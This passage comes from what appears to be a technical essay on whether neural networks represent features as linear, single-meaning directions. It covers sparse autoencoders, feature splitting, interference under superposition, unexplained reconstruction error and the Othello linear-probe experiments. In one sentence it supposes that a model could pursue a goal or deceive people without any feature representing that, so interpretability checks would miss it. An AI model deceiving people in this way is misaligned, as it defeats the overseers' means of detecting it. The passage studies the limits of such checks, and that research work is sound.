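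The formula does not avoid the combination features in Smith's example. If all nine combinations are equally common, each of the six basic features has probability 1/3, and together they need 6 × 0.918 = 5.5 bits. Each combination has probability 1/9, and the nine need 9 × 0.503 = 4.5 bits, so memorisation scores better. This happens because the formula counts the bits for each feature separately, even though every object has exactly one colour and one shape. A code that used this fact would need log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits with either dictionary. The six directions do take less space to write down, but they are written down only once, so the saving per input becomes negligible over many inputs.

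New combinations can distinguish the two dictionaries. If the SAE's training data had no blue triangles, the six basic directions could still reconstruct one. The directions for the other eight combinations could not, because an SAE can add directions but not subtract them. Which dictionary is right therefore depends on how the network handles cases outside the SAE's training data, so a good fit to that data isn't enough to settle it.

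Smith next objects that some variables may have no meaning in isolation. A program that repeats a step keeps a counter of the repetitions. If a network stored such a counter along a direction, the counter would satisfy the first step of the argument, but no property of the input text would correspond to it. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and for a counter this method would give a wrong label or none. Smith argues that ruling out such counters in language models would mean claiming that a model can perform only shallow computations each time it produces a word, though he doesn't claim that models contain such counters.

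A feature with a plausible label may still do something else. In a study of how small language models handle relative clauses, Smith found SAE features that the model used to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most suggested narrower meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes a related failure called feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. This is a nuisance for exploration but a serious problem for a plan that relies on checking every label, because the label is wrong on exactly the inputs where the other feature activates instead.

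### Knowledge that no feature stores

Smith argues against the first step using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if an identifiable part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it reliably behaves as though it had the information, but no part of it stands for it.

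A chess player who knows how knights move might store the rule and look it up, but something then has to apply the rule. If applying it required a second stored rule, applying the second would require a third, and so on. At some point the system must act correctly without consulting anything, so explicit representation can't account for everything it does. Even the knight's move might not be stored as a rule, but spread over many habits and heuristics without a feature of its own.

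Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the better average outcome. Smith concedes that the preference has to appear somewhere in the program, but the reasons for it may not be written down anywhere. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it doesn't show that language models have it. AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that engineers wrote around the network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model.

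Tacit knowledge is also weaker evidence against the strong version than it first appears, because the strong version covers only features that a network uses. If no part of the network represents the knight's move, a defender can say that the network does not use that feature. But the defender must then accept that a catalogue of the network's features would leave out something that governs its behaviour. In Smith's biological example, many organisms act as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, through many separate behaviours, without representing that goal anywhere. If a model pursued a goal or deceived people in the same way, a search for the direction that represents the goal would find nothing. For the same reason, if a model can recall a fact that no SAE has a feature for, that need not be evidence of an undiscovered feature.

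Another objection is that saying a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" tells us where the network stores the answer, but not how it computes it. A feature that only detects Arabic letters and one that is sensitive to Arabic grammar could have the same label, though the second requires a far more complicated computation. And if understanding a concept consisted of activating its feature, something would have to understand the feature, which starts a regress like the one in the chess example.

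Smith later reviewed his essay and judged that this regress had probably always ruled out any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. He wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong in the title, instead of writing that it "could be wrong". He had been polite because he expected most of his readers to hold the view, but he thought far fewer researchers held it by the time of the review.

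His verdict on the regress seems too broad. The regress shows that a catalogue of features can't explain a computation by itself, just as a list of a program's variables doesn't explain what the program does with them. But it doesn't show that any variable lacks a direction or that any direction lacks a single meaning. A defender could add a description of the operations that connect the features. That description would then provide most of the explanation, and the safety plan would have to include checks on the operations as well as the features.

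### The case for directions

Smith worked on SAEs and did not think the method had failed. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave theoretical reasons to expect directions in superposition, which implied that a method like the SAE should find meaningful ones. SAEs did find them, and he regarded this as very good science. He also cited single directions that reliably control a model's behavior, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a direction that determines whether a model refuses a request.

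Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, documented a few such features in detail. They trained SAEs on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and one of their features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron had the same function. The effect on predictions is the most persuasive evidence, because the SAE was trained only to reconstruct activations, without any information about how the model used them.

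"Towards Monosemanticity" chose these features because they were easy to analyse, so we can't judge the average feature by the Arabic one. Features in a single-layer model also affect the output almost linearly, which makes linear features more likely than in a deep network. A more general test used a second model, trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The paper matched each SAE feature from the first model with the most similar one from the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when it matched neurons. Features are therefore more reproducible than neurons, at least between two small models trained on the same data.

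None of this evidence requires monosemanticity. One can drop the second step and still claim that directions are the network's internal format, whatever those directions mean. In his review, Smith called this reading more defensible and more interesting, though he remained sceptical of it. Its advantage is that the claim about the mechanism does not depend on anyone's ability to label features.

### Could an experiment tell a false hypothesis from an uninterpretable network?

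The weaker reading also has a problem, which readers discussed in the comments on Smith's essay. If researchers fail to find interpretable features in some part of a network, the strong version may be false there, or it may be true of features that people can't understand. One commenter thought that existing techniques could not tell these cases apart. Another asked whether any experiment could, even in principle. A third reply was that the question depends on first defining "feature" without reference to human interpretation.

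Smith thought it would be strong evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis if someone found a structure that a network clearly used in its computation but that couldn't be described in terms of directions. His example was the circular representation of weekdays, which is evidence against at least the claim that all features are one-dimensional. He admitted that a defender could always widen the definition of "feature", and said the original hypothesis was hard to refute because it was vague.

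A commenter then suggested that such structures are everywhere, since about half of a typical language model is layers that apply nonlinear functions. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading of those layers. But *Toy Models of Superposition* describes them as approximately operating on directions, with the remainder behaving like noise. The commenter replied that if the operations can be arbitrarily nonlinear, the hypothesis has very little content.

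Smith's remark about noise suggests a test that needs no labels. Researchers could take a fixed dictionary of directions, replace each activation with its reconstruction as a sum of a few of them, and run the rest of the network on the result. If the network computes with directions, what the reconstruction leaves out is noise and the network should behave as before, even if nobody can interpret a single direction. If its behaviour changes, either the network uses something other than directions or the dictionary is wrong. To rule out the second explanation, researchers need a way to recognise the right dictionary.

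### The search for one true dictionary

In the same discussion, Smith said that stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict a set of true features on which large or well-tuned SAEs should converge, perhaps with a visible jump in performance when they reach the right size. He knew of no evidence for such convergence, even in toy models.

There was some evidence from synthetic data, however. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed defining features as the simplest factorization of a network's activations. If *A* is a table of activations, the aim is to write it as *A* = *SD*, where *D* is a dictionary of directions and *S* records how strongly each one is active on each input. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it can make *S* sparser, so that *S* takes less. The total may therefore be smallest at some intermediate size. The team generated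 sparse data from a known number of features, projected it into 32 dimensions and tried dictionaries of different sizes. Dictionaries with the true number of features gave the best available trade-off between error and total information, which showed up as a "bounce" in the plot of one against the other.

They wrote that finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". This was the kind of risky prediction Popper asked for. Five months later, Bricken and colleagues reported that the total information was a poor guide for the activations of their one-layer language model. It did not generally correspond to how interpretable or sparse the features were, and a code with hundreds of features active at once could score better than a much sparser one. They went back to judging SAEs by a combination of inspection, reconstruction error and other measures. The evidence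 the team had hoped for did not appear, but this does not refute the idea of true features, since the measure may have been flawed.

Ayonrinde and colleagues did find a best dictionary size on real data, but they trained those SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits, not on a network's activations. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, medium-sized dictionaries gave the shortest description, and their features looked like pen strokes. Smaller dictionaries gave small fragments, and larger ones gave whole memorised digits. For the language model GPT-2, they calculated that a typical SAE needs about 1,400 bits per token, compared with about 5,400 for the raw activations. This comparison slightly favours the SAE, which loses 7% of the variance. It shows that sparse directions compress the activations well, but not that one dictionary is best.

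In practice, the features change as the dictionary grows, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. With 512 features, their SAE had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, which responded to letters, to digits and to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 it had many more. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of true features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise these. According to Smith's essay, Leo Gao, who worked on SAEs at OpenAI, objected that an unlimited dictionary could store one direction for each data point. The conjecture is testable only with a prediction of the size at which splitting should stop.

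In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be broken down further). To test completeness, they inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Features with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For instance, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in an SAE with 768. But anyone who believes in a very long list of true features would also expect small dictionaries to be incomplete.

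The results of their atomicity test are more of a problem for the idea. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions that a first SAE had learned, which broke each direction into about four simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein became a combination of directions for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with E, among others. When a language model saw only descriptions of the parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. One would expect this from Smith's coloured shapes, with a large dictionary memorising combinations of features that a smaller one lists separately.

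But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may be error, or it may be specific to Einstein rather than shared with other famous scientists. In the second case, Einstein could have his own feature that lies near related ones. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They were unsure whether canonical units exist, but concluded that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to find them.

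SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random starting weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They recommended treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

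The newest evidence is more favourable to the hypothesis in some respects. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%, because the models and dictionary sizes differ. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features more often referred to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

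Such a large stable core would be hard to explain if a network had no preferred set of directions. But the core might partly reflect the data or the training method rather than the network, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights also yield features with plausible descriptions.

The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. Different runs seem to divide that region along different axes. By one measure, however, the region has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, so the overlap between runs is less striking than it would be for a small region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they had planted features confined to a few dimensions, and the SAEs found the right region but not the planted features.

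The SAEs missed a true dictionary that existed in the artificial data, so a failure to converge does not prove that a network has no such dictionary. Barez and colleagues explain that such a method can reliably recover the true directions if they are close enough to orthogonal, but that when many are similar, several different combinations can produce the same activation. They think similar directions are probably unavoidable in language models. The strong version can therefore be true of a network even if nobody can determine its dictionary from the activations. This would not help the safety plan, which needs a list that researchers can write down and know to be complete.

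One proposed remedy is to change the network so that each activation has only one description in terms of features. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that attempts this by training a language model further, together with an SAE whose directions are forced to be nearly orthogonal. If this works in large models, researchers would have networks with a dictionary they can recover, but they would not learn from this whether ordinary networks have one.

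## Can superposition explain away any failed test?

Defenders of the hypothesis can blame almost any failed test on superposition, because interference can spoil a linear measurement even when every feature has its own direction. This explanation is sometimes right, but researchers can calculate how large the interference should be, and in some cases it is far too small to account for the failure.

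### How large interference is

Suppose a layer's activation is the weighted sum $h = \sum_i x_i W_i$, where every direction $W_i$ has length 1. Taking the dot product with the direction of feature *j* gives

$$W_j \cdot h = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \cos\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of features *i* and *j*. The first term is the value we want, and the sum is the interference. Absent features add nothing, so only the features active on that input matter.

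Suppose ten other features are active at strength 1, and each has a cosine of either 0.1 or −0.1 with feature *j*. If all ten cosines are positive, the errors add up to 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the reading is 1 when feature *j* is absent and 2 when it is present at strength 1. If the signs are random, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error is √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32.

Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√*d*. If *k* other features are active at strength 1, the typical error is therefore √(*k*/*d*). With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, it is 0.16.

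The number of features that the network stores does not appear in this formula. There is a minimum amount of overlap, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, derive for any arrangement of *m* directions in *d* dimensions. It implies that the typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two features is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

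For 4,096 dimensions this is 0.0156 with either a million or a billion features. A defender therefore can't explain a large error just by supposing that the network stores many more features than anyone has found. The extra features would also have to be active on the inputs where the error occurs.

### Which failures it can cover

The simplest case is a linear probe that scores low. Shi and colleagues describe a network that stores two features in a single number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, where each feature is independently present (1) or absent (0). The best linear estimate of $x_1$ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. If each feature is present 1% of the time, a decoder that first sets negative values of $h$ to zero explains 99%. They conclude that a low score for a linear probe need not mean that the feature is absent.

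However, the result depends on how one scores the probe. If the probe only has to classify feature 1 as present or absent, it can output "present" whenever *h* is above 0.5. It is then wrong only when both features are present, which happens on one input in 10,000.

Someone who blames a failed probe on interference can still claim that the feature is represented linearly. But if no linear function can recover the feature accurately, they must also concede that it is not linearly accessible.

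Suppose a feature is either present or absent, and no linear probe with a threshold can separate the inputs that have it from those that don't. Garg and colleagues also prove that no single neuron in the next layer can then separate them, even with an added constant and a ReLU. The main theoretical reason to expect linear features was that the next layer could read them in one step. So a defender who accepts that the probe failed because of interference has to explain how the network reads the feature instead.

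Steering has the same problem in reverse. Adding $\alpha W_j$ to an activation changes the reading of every other feature $i$ by $\alpha \cos \theta_{ij}$. If the cosine is 0.1, steering with $\alpha = 10$ raises the other feature's reading by 1, as if that feature had appeared in the text. An unwanted side effect therefore doesn't show that the steering vector is wrong, or that the network lacks a direction for the concept.

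When an SAE fails to reconstruct part of an activation, the usual reply is that the missing part consists of features the SAE has not yet learned. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's July 2024 updates that such features could be the "dark matter" of neural networks. His evidence included San Francisco coffee shops for which the SAE had no features. He added that a model may also have features for individual memorised passages, and that these would be numerous and extremely rare. He compared SAEs to a telescope that first showed the brightest stars and now shows fainter ones, but said the vast majority of features might stay invisible because they are so rare. He thought it might be effectively impossible to find features below some frequency unless the methods became far more efficient, and suggested studying them indirectly.

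### When the numbers do not fit

The earlier probe for a black piece on a board should have been right 95% of the time but was right only 70%. Suppose that half of the test positions have the feature, that its strength is 1 when present, and that the probe's threshold is halfway between 0 and 1. If the interference follows a bell curve, an accuracy of 70% requires a typical error of 0.95. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and random directions, about 3,700 other features would have to be active at once to produce that much interference. Superposition works only because few features are active at a time, so this explanation would undermine the theory it relies on.

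Ten active features could produce the same error if each had a cosine of about 0.3 with the feature we want. This explanation is reasonable but much more specific. If it is right, the probe should fail at positions where those ten features are active and work at the others, and researchers should be able to identify the ten features.

A trained probe can often read a feature accurately even when the feature's direction overlaps strongly with another's. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a cosine of 0.6. Reading "cat" along its own direction gives an error of 0.6 whenever the text is happy. But the probe vector (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 for "happy". Training tends to find a vector like this, which Garg and colleagues illustrate with the same two features. Because a trained probe can avoid some of the interference,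 the figure of 3,700 is, if anything, too low.

### How many features can a layer store and read?

The mathematics of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements, gives more exact limits. Let *m* be the number of features, *k* the largest number active at once, and *d* the number of dimensions. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to

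$$k \log(m/k)$$

is enough to recover every combination of *k* features exactly. The decoder looks for the solution with the smallest total strength that reproduces the activation, which no linear function can do.

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are necessary if fixed linear probes have to read every feature to within an error ε, for every combination of *k* features. They prove that a number proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and that at least a number proportional to

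$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$$

is necessary. The requirement thus grows almost with the square of *k*. But since *m* appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

To show that $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough, they choose directions at random and make every cosine smaller than ε/*k*, so that even *k* errors with the same sign cannot add up to more than ε. This guards against the worst possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers an ordinary combination instead. If the directions are random and independent of which features are active, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. Without other noise, the error then stays below ε for all *m* features, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

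$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

This grows in proportion to *k* instead of *k*². The table gives the numbers for a million features, a permitted error of 0.5, and δ = 0.01.

| Active features | Any decoder, every combination (times an unspecified constant) | Linear probes, every combination | Linear probes, one given combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 25,800 | 1,530 |
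| 20 | 216 | 103,000 | 3,060 |
| 100 | 921 | 2.6 million | 15,300 |

All of these sizes are sufficient, and smaller ones may also work. The third column's figure for 100 active features is useless as a design, since a million dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own dimension. The second and fourth columns are more relevant to failed tests. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can support linear probes that are accurate on nearly all combinations of 20 features, although some probe may fail on a few combinations.

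Researchers usually test one probe at a time. For a single feature, the same argument replaces 2*m* with 2 in the formula, and a layer with 4,096 dimensions can then tolerate 96 active features. Interference between randomly arranged features therefore predicts that a probe should work on most inputs and fail on rare ones, not that it should do badly on ordinary text.

Vompa tested the theory in simulations with artificial features, running 40,000 trials per setting, and found that an estimate based on the bell curve came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative, though, because training doesn't scatter directions uniformly at random.

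### Which features occur together

How much an overlap matters depends on how often the overlapping features occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, only one of two features is present, and the network must not detect the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network must not confuse them with, for example, one feature at double strength. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, alternating interference arises on about 2% of inputs and simultaneous interference on 0.01%. Toy models tend to learn overlaps that cause alternating interference, which a ReLU can often remove, but not overlaps that would cause much simultaneous interference. Features that exclude each other, such as two different phrases at the same place in a text, can overlap without ever causing simultaneous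 interference.

Features that often occur together may also overlap because interference between them can be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference can help, although according to a 2023 note in Anthropic's updates it "always seems harmful". If two features are correlated, a network can give them similar directions, so that the presence of one raises the reading of the other. The higher reading is partly correct, because the other feature is probably present too.

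Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December". If their directions have a cosine of 0.3, a text that activates "Christmas" at strength 1 raises the reading for "December" by 0.3. The higher reading is usually right, but it is wrong for a text about Christmas in July. So if someone claims that a December probe fails because of interference from "Christmas", they are predicting that it will read too high on texts about Christmas in other months. That is much riskier than predicting that the probe will be noisy.

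### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers have tested the dark matter argument most directly by studying the errors of SAEs. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used other groups' published SAEs for three open language models, two versions of Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). For each of about 247,000 activations, they subtracted the SAE's reconstruction to get an error vector. They then fitted a linear function to predict the error vector from the activation, using 150,000 of the activations, and tested it on the rest.

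Features missing from an SAE should produce a predictable error. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 2) and the SAE has learned only the direction (1, 0). It reconstructs (3, 0), so the error is (0, 2). A linear function that keeps the second entry and replaces the first with zero gives the error for any activation.

The SAE's own errors, by contrast, can be nonlinear even when the feature is linear. Suppose the SAE leaves out any feature with a strength below 1. Then the error is 0.5 for a feature of strength 0.5 and 0 for a feature of strength 2, and no linear function fits both. The "nonlinear error" that Engels and colleagues describe is therefore not necessarily evidence of a nonlinear representation.

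Between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors was linearly predictable, depending on the SAE, and the share was smaller for SAEs with more features. This fits the dark matter argument, since a larger dictionary leaves fewer features to find. But in the middle layers that the study examined most closely, the unpredictable part of the error stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' total variance as the dictionaries grew, if the number of active features was held constant. In some other layers it fell somewhat.

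Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same words as smaller ones. If making an SAE larger only added missing features, we might expect it to improve a lot on the words whose features it had learned and change little on the others.

Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for layer 20 of the larger Gemma model. If *n* is the number of features in the dictionary, the unexplained fraction of the variance is

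$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}.$$

By this formula, an SAE with 16,000 features leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and one with a million leaves about 22%. An SAE with unlimited features would still leave 18.6%. The last figure is extrapolated well beyond any SAE in the study, but if it's even roughly right, adding features will explain less than half of the variance that the 16,000-feature SAE misses.

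To interpret the remainder, Engels and colleagues divided the error into missing features, mistakes introduced by the SAE, and a "dense" component that is not a sum of a few directions and could be random noise or a nonlinear feature. They suspected that the unpredictable error came mostly from the SAE's mistakes. To check, they used SAE reconstructions, whose true features they knew, as artificial activations and added measured amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense component and the SAE's mistakes correlated closely with the added amounts (0.98 and 0.90, respectively). The method didn't work on artificial activations made from random directions, so we can't be sure that it works on real ones.

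The more serious problem for the hypothesis comes from two extrapolations by Engels and colleagues. The total error levels off above the unpredictable error, so even a very large SAE would leave some linearly predictable error. That error would have to come from the dense component, because an SAE that large would already have learned the sparse features and, on their account, the error would not come from the SAE's mistakes either. A dense component would not refute the weak version of the hypothesis, which they explicitly adopt, but it would count against the claim that the whole activation is a sparse sum of directions.

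The remainder affects the model's predictions too. When Engels and colleagues put either part of the error back into the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the direction we would expect if the unpredictable part contained fewer missing features, but they are small.

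Very rare features are a poor explanation for an error of this size. The SAEs in the comparison had about 60 features active at a time. If these explain 69% of the variance, and the missing features are about equally strong and nearly orthogonal, about 27 more features would have to be active on a typical word. If each of them occurs on one word in 100 million, the model would need about 2.7 billion of them, but it has only 9 billion parameters. Olah claimed that rare features may be the majority of all features, which could be true even if they account for very little of the variance. His claim is easy to confuse with the claim that rare features explain the error, because researchers have used "dark matter" for both the undiscovered features and the unexplained variance.

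### Do better methods reduce the error?

If interference prevents an SAE from identifying the active features, a better way of identifying them should reduce its error. A standard SAE decides which features are active in one step, by taking weighted sums and applying a threshold. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions fixed and replaced this step with a search that repeatedly looks for the features that best explain what is still unexplained. The search reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part of the error almost unchanged. Misidentified features were apparently not the main source of that part, unless the search makes similar mistakes.

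Vompa got larger improvements by training the directions together with a search of this kind. In a vision model, explained variance rose from 70% to 76%. In the language model Qwen3-4B, inserting the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions less than half as much as inserting a standard SAE's. But another iterative method did more damage when it ran for more steps. Better reconstruction also doesn't prove that the features are better. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark with known features in which such search methods lowered the error by exploiting the overlap between true directions, without finding those directions.

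An extreme case comes from an experiment by Korznikov and others, which Shi and colleagues also report. The activations were sums of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, and the SAEs had room for 3,200 features. Two standard types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the true directions. So a falling reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE is finding the missing features.

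*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tried a different remedy, training SAEs only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma model, and a linear function could predict less of the remaining error. So part of the dark matter consisted of features that a general SAE had no room for. The rest was harder to remove, as it was with larger dictionaries.

The error figures can be misleading. In many language models, a few extremely large values, known as massive activations, put most of the variance along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten models and measured the error with and without this direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Nearly 99.9% of the total variance lay along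 that direction, which the SAEs reproduced almost perfectly, so the overall score barely reflected their errors elsewhere.

They then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. This reduced the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested. About a third of the apparent dark matter in Qwen was therefore an artefact of the training method, and can be explained without undiscovered features or a failure of linearity.

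### Interference in the weights

Superposition should also affect the connections between features. In Anthropic's 2023 note on the subject, Olah observed that if the features of two successive layers are in superposition, so are the weights that connect them. Suppose there is a real connection of strength 1 from feature *a* in the first layer to feature *b* in the second. Two other features, *a′* and *b′*, then appear to have a connection of strength

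$$\cos\theta_{aa'} \times \cos\theta_{bb'}.$$

If both cosines are 0.1, the spurious connection has a strength of only 0.01. But pairs of features far outnumber features. If 10,000 real connections each contribute a spurious 0.01 with random signs, the contributions typically add up to a strength of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, as large as a real connection. A researcher tracing a network's computation could then mistake interference for part of the mechanism.

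In 2025, Olah and others proposed a toy model that separates these interference weights from the ones that do the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which presents a method for ranking the parts of a network by importance, reproduces the toy model and applies the method to its connections. Setting all but the highest-ranked connections to zero lowered the model's error. This is good evidence that the deleted connections were interference, because deleting part of the mechanism should have raised the error.

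Elhage and colleagues had found a related sign of interference in a small network that computes absolute values. One neuron stored two features with unequal weights, and another neuron inhibited an output exactly when interference would have raised it. This made the interference negative, so the output ReLU removed most of it. If large models contain similar circuits, finding one would confirm that two particular features interfere. So far the evidence comes from toy models, where researchers know the true features in advance.

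### When the reply is legitimate

Interference is a testable auxiliary hypothesis when someone uses it to predict a probe's error, not only to excuse it. The error should grow with the square root of the number of active features, so four times as many features should produce about twice the error. If a probe does just as badly on inputs with very few active features, it must have another problem. If a defender names the interfering features, researchers can subtract $x_iW_i$ for each one from the activation and apply the probe again. The reading should change by exactly the amount in the formula, and the probe should start to work.

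Anyone who explains a failed test by appealing to undiscovered features needs an independent way to find them. Shi and colleagues describe a study of networks trained on chess games, in which the best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board and linear probes scored 0.98. The explanation was correct in that case, because the probes showed that the missing information was linearly accessible and that the SAEs had failed to extract it. For the San Francisco coffee shops, one could train an SAE on text about the city. If it still had no features for shops that the model could describe in detail, the claim that these features exist would have failed a fair test.

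The reply becomes an ad hoc rescue when nobody says which features are responsible, how often they are active or how one might detect them. Features that are too rare for any method to find are compatible with every possible SAE error, including the error we would see if the network used a nonlinear code. Dismissing small errors as noise and attributing large ones to undiscovered features is also ad hoc unless one sets the threshold beforehand.

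By this standard, only the part of the SAE error that shrinks as dictionaries grow supports the explanation that features are missing. Some error seems to persist, and Shi and colleagues point out that the theory of interference doesn't predict it either. The theory's bounds concern how accurately linear functions can read features, while an SAE is a nonlinear function that reconstructs activations. Anyone who attributes the persistent error to superposition still has to derive how large that error should be.

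## When a linear probe fails, may the encoded variable be redefined?

When interference is too small to explain a failed probe, a defender of the hypothesis can reply that the researchers tested the wrong variable. The network may have a direction for a closely related property that they didn't train the probe on. This reply is well regarded because of research on a small language model that learned the board game Othello.

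### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change discs several squares away, so working out the current board requires following the whole game.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an 8-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only the names of squares, such as "E3", and learned to predict a legal next move without being told about the board or the rules. Its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the training data left out every game that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

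They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, and linear probes on an untrained network did only slightly worse, at about 27%. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7%.

To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations step by step until the nonlinear probe reported a different colour for one disc. Over 1,000 positions, the model's predictions then differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.22 squares, compared with 2.23 without the adjustment. The adjustments also worked for boards that no legal game could produce. Adjustments based on the linear probes performed worse than no adjustment. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential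 way". This looked like a clear counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, because the model used the board state and no linear probe could read it.

Neel Nanda then looked for interpretable neurons in the same model. One neuron seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, when black plays, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. The pattern makes sense if the neuron detects "their disc on D1 and my disc on E2" from the point of view of the player about to move.

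In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and compared them with the earlier kinds of probe on 1,000 new games.

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of the square at that move | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
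| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Steering also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a square's "mine" vector to the activations at several layers to turn the opponent's disc there into the mover's own. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 without any intervention.

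### Why the linear probes could not read colour

Let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The colour is then the product of the other two, *c* = *mt*:

| Owner, *m* | Turn, *t* | Colour, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mine) | 1 (black) | 1 (black) |
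| −1 (yours) | −1 (white) | 1 (black) |
| 1 (mine) | −1 (white) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (yours) | 1 (black) | −1 (white) |

Suppose a layer has directions for *m* and *t*, and a linear probe computes $\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

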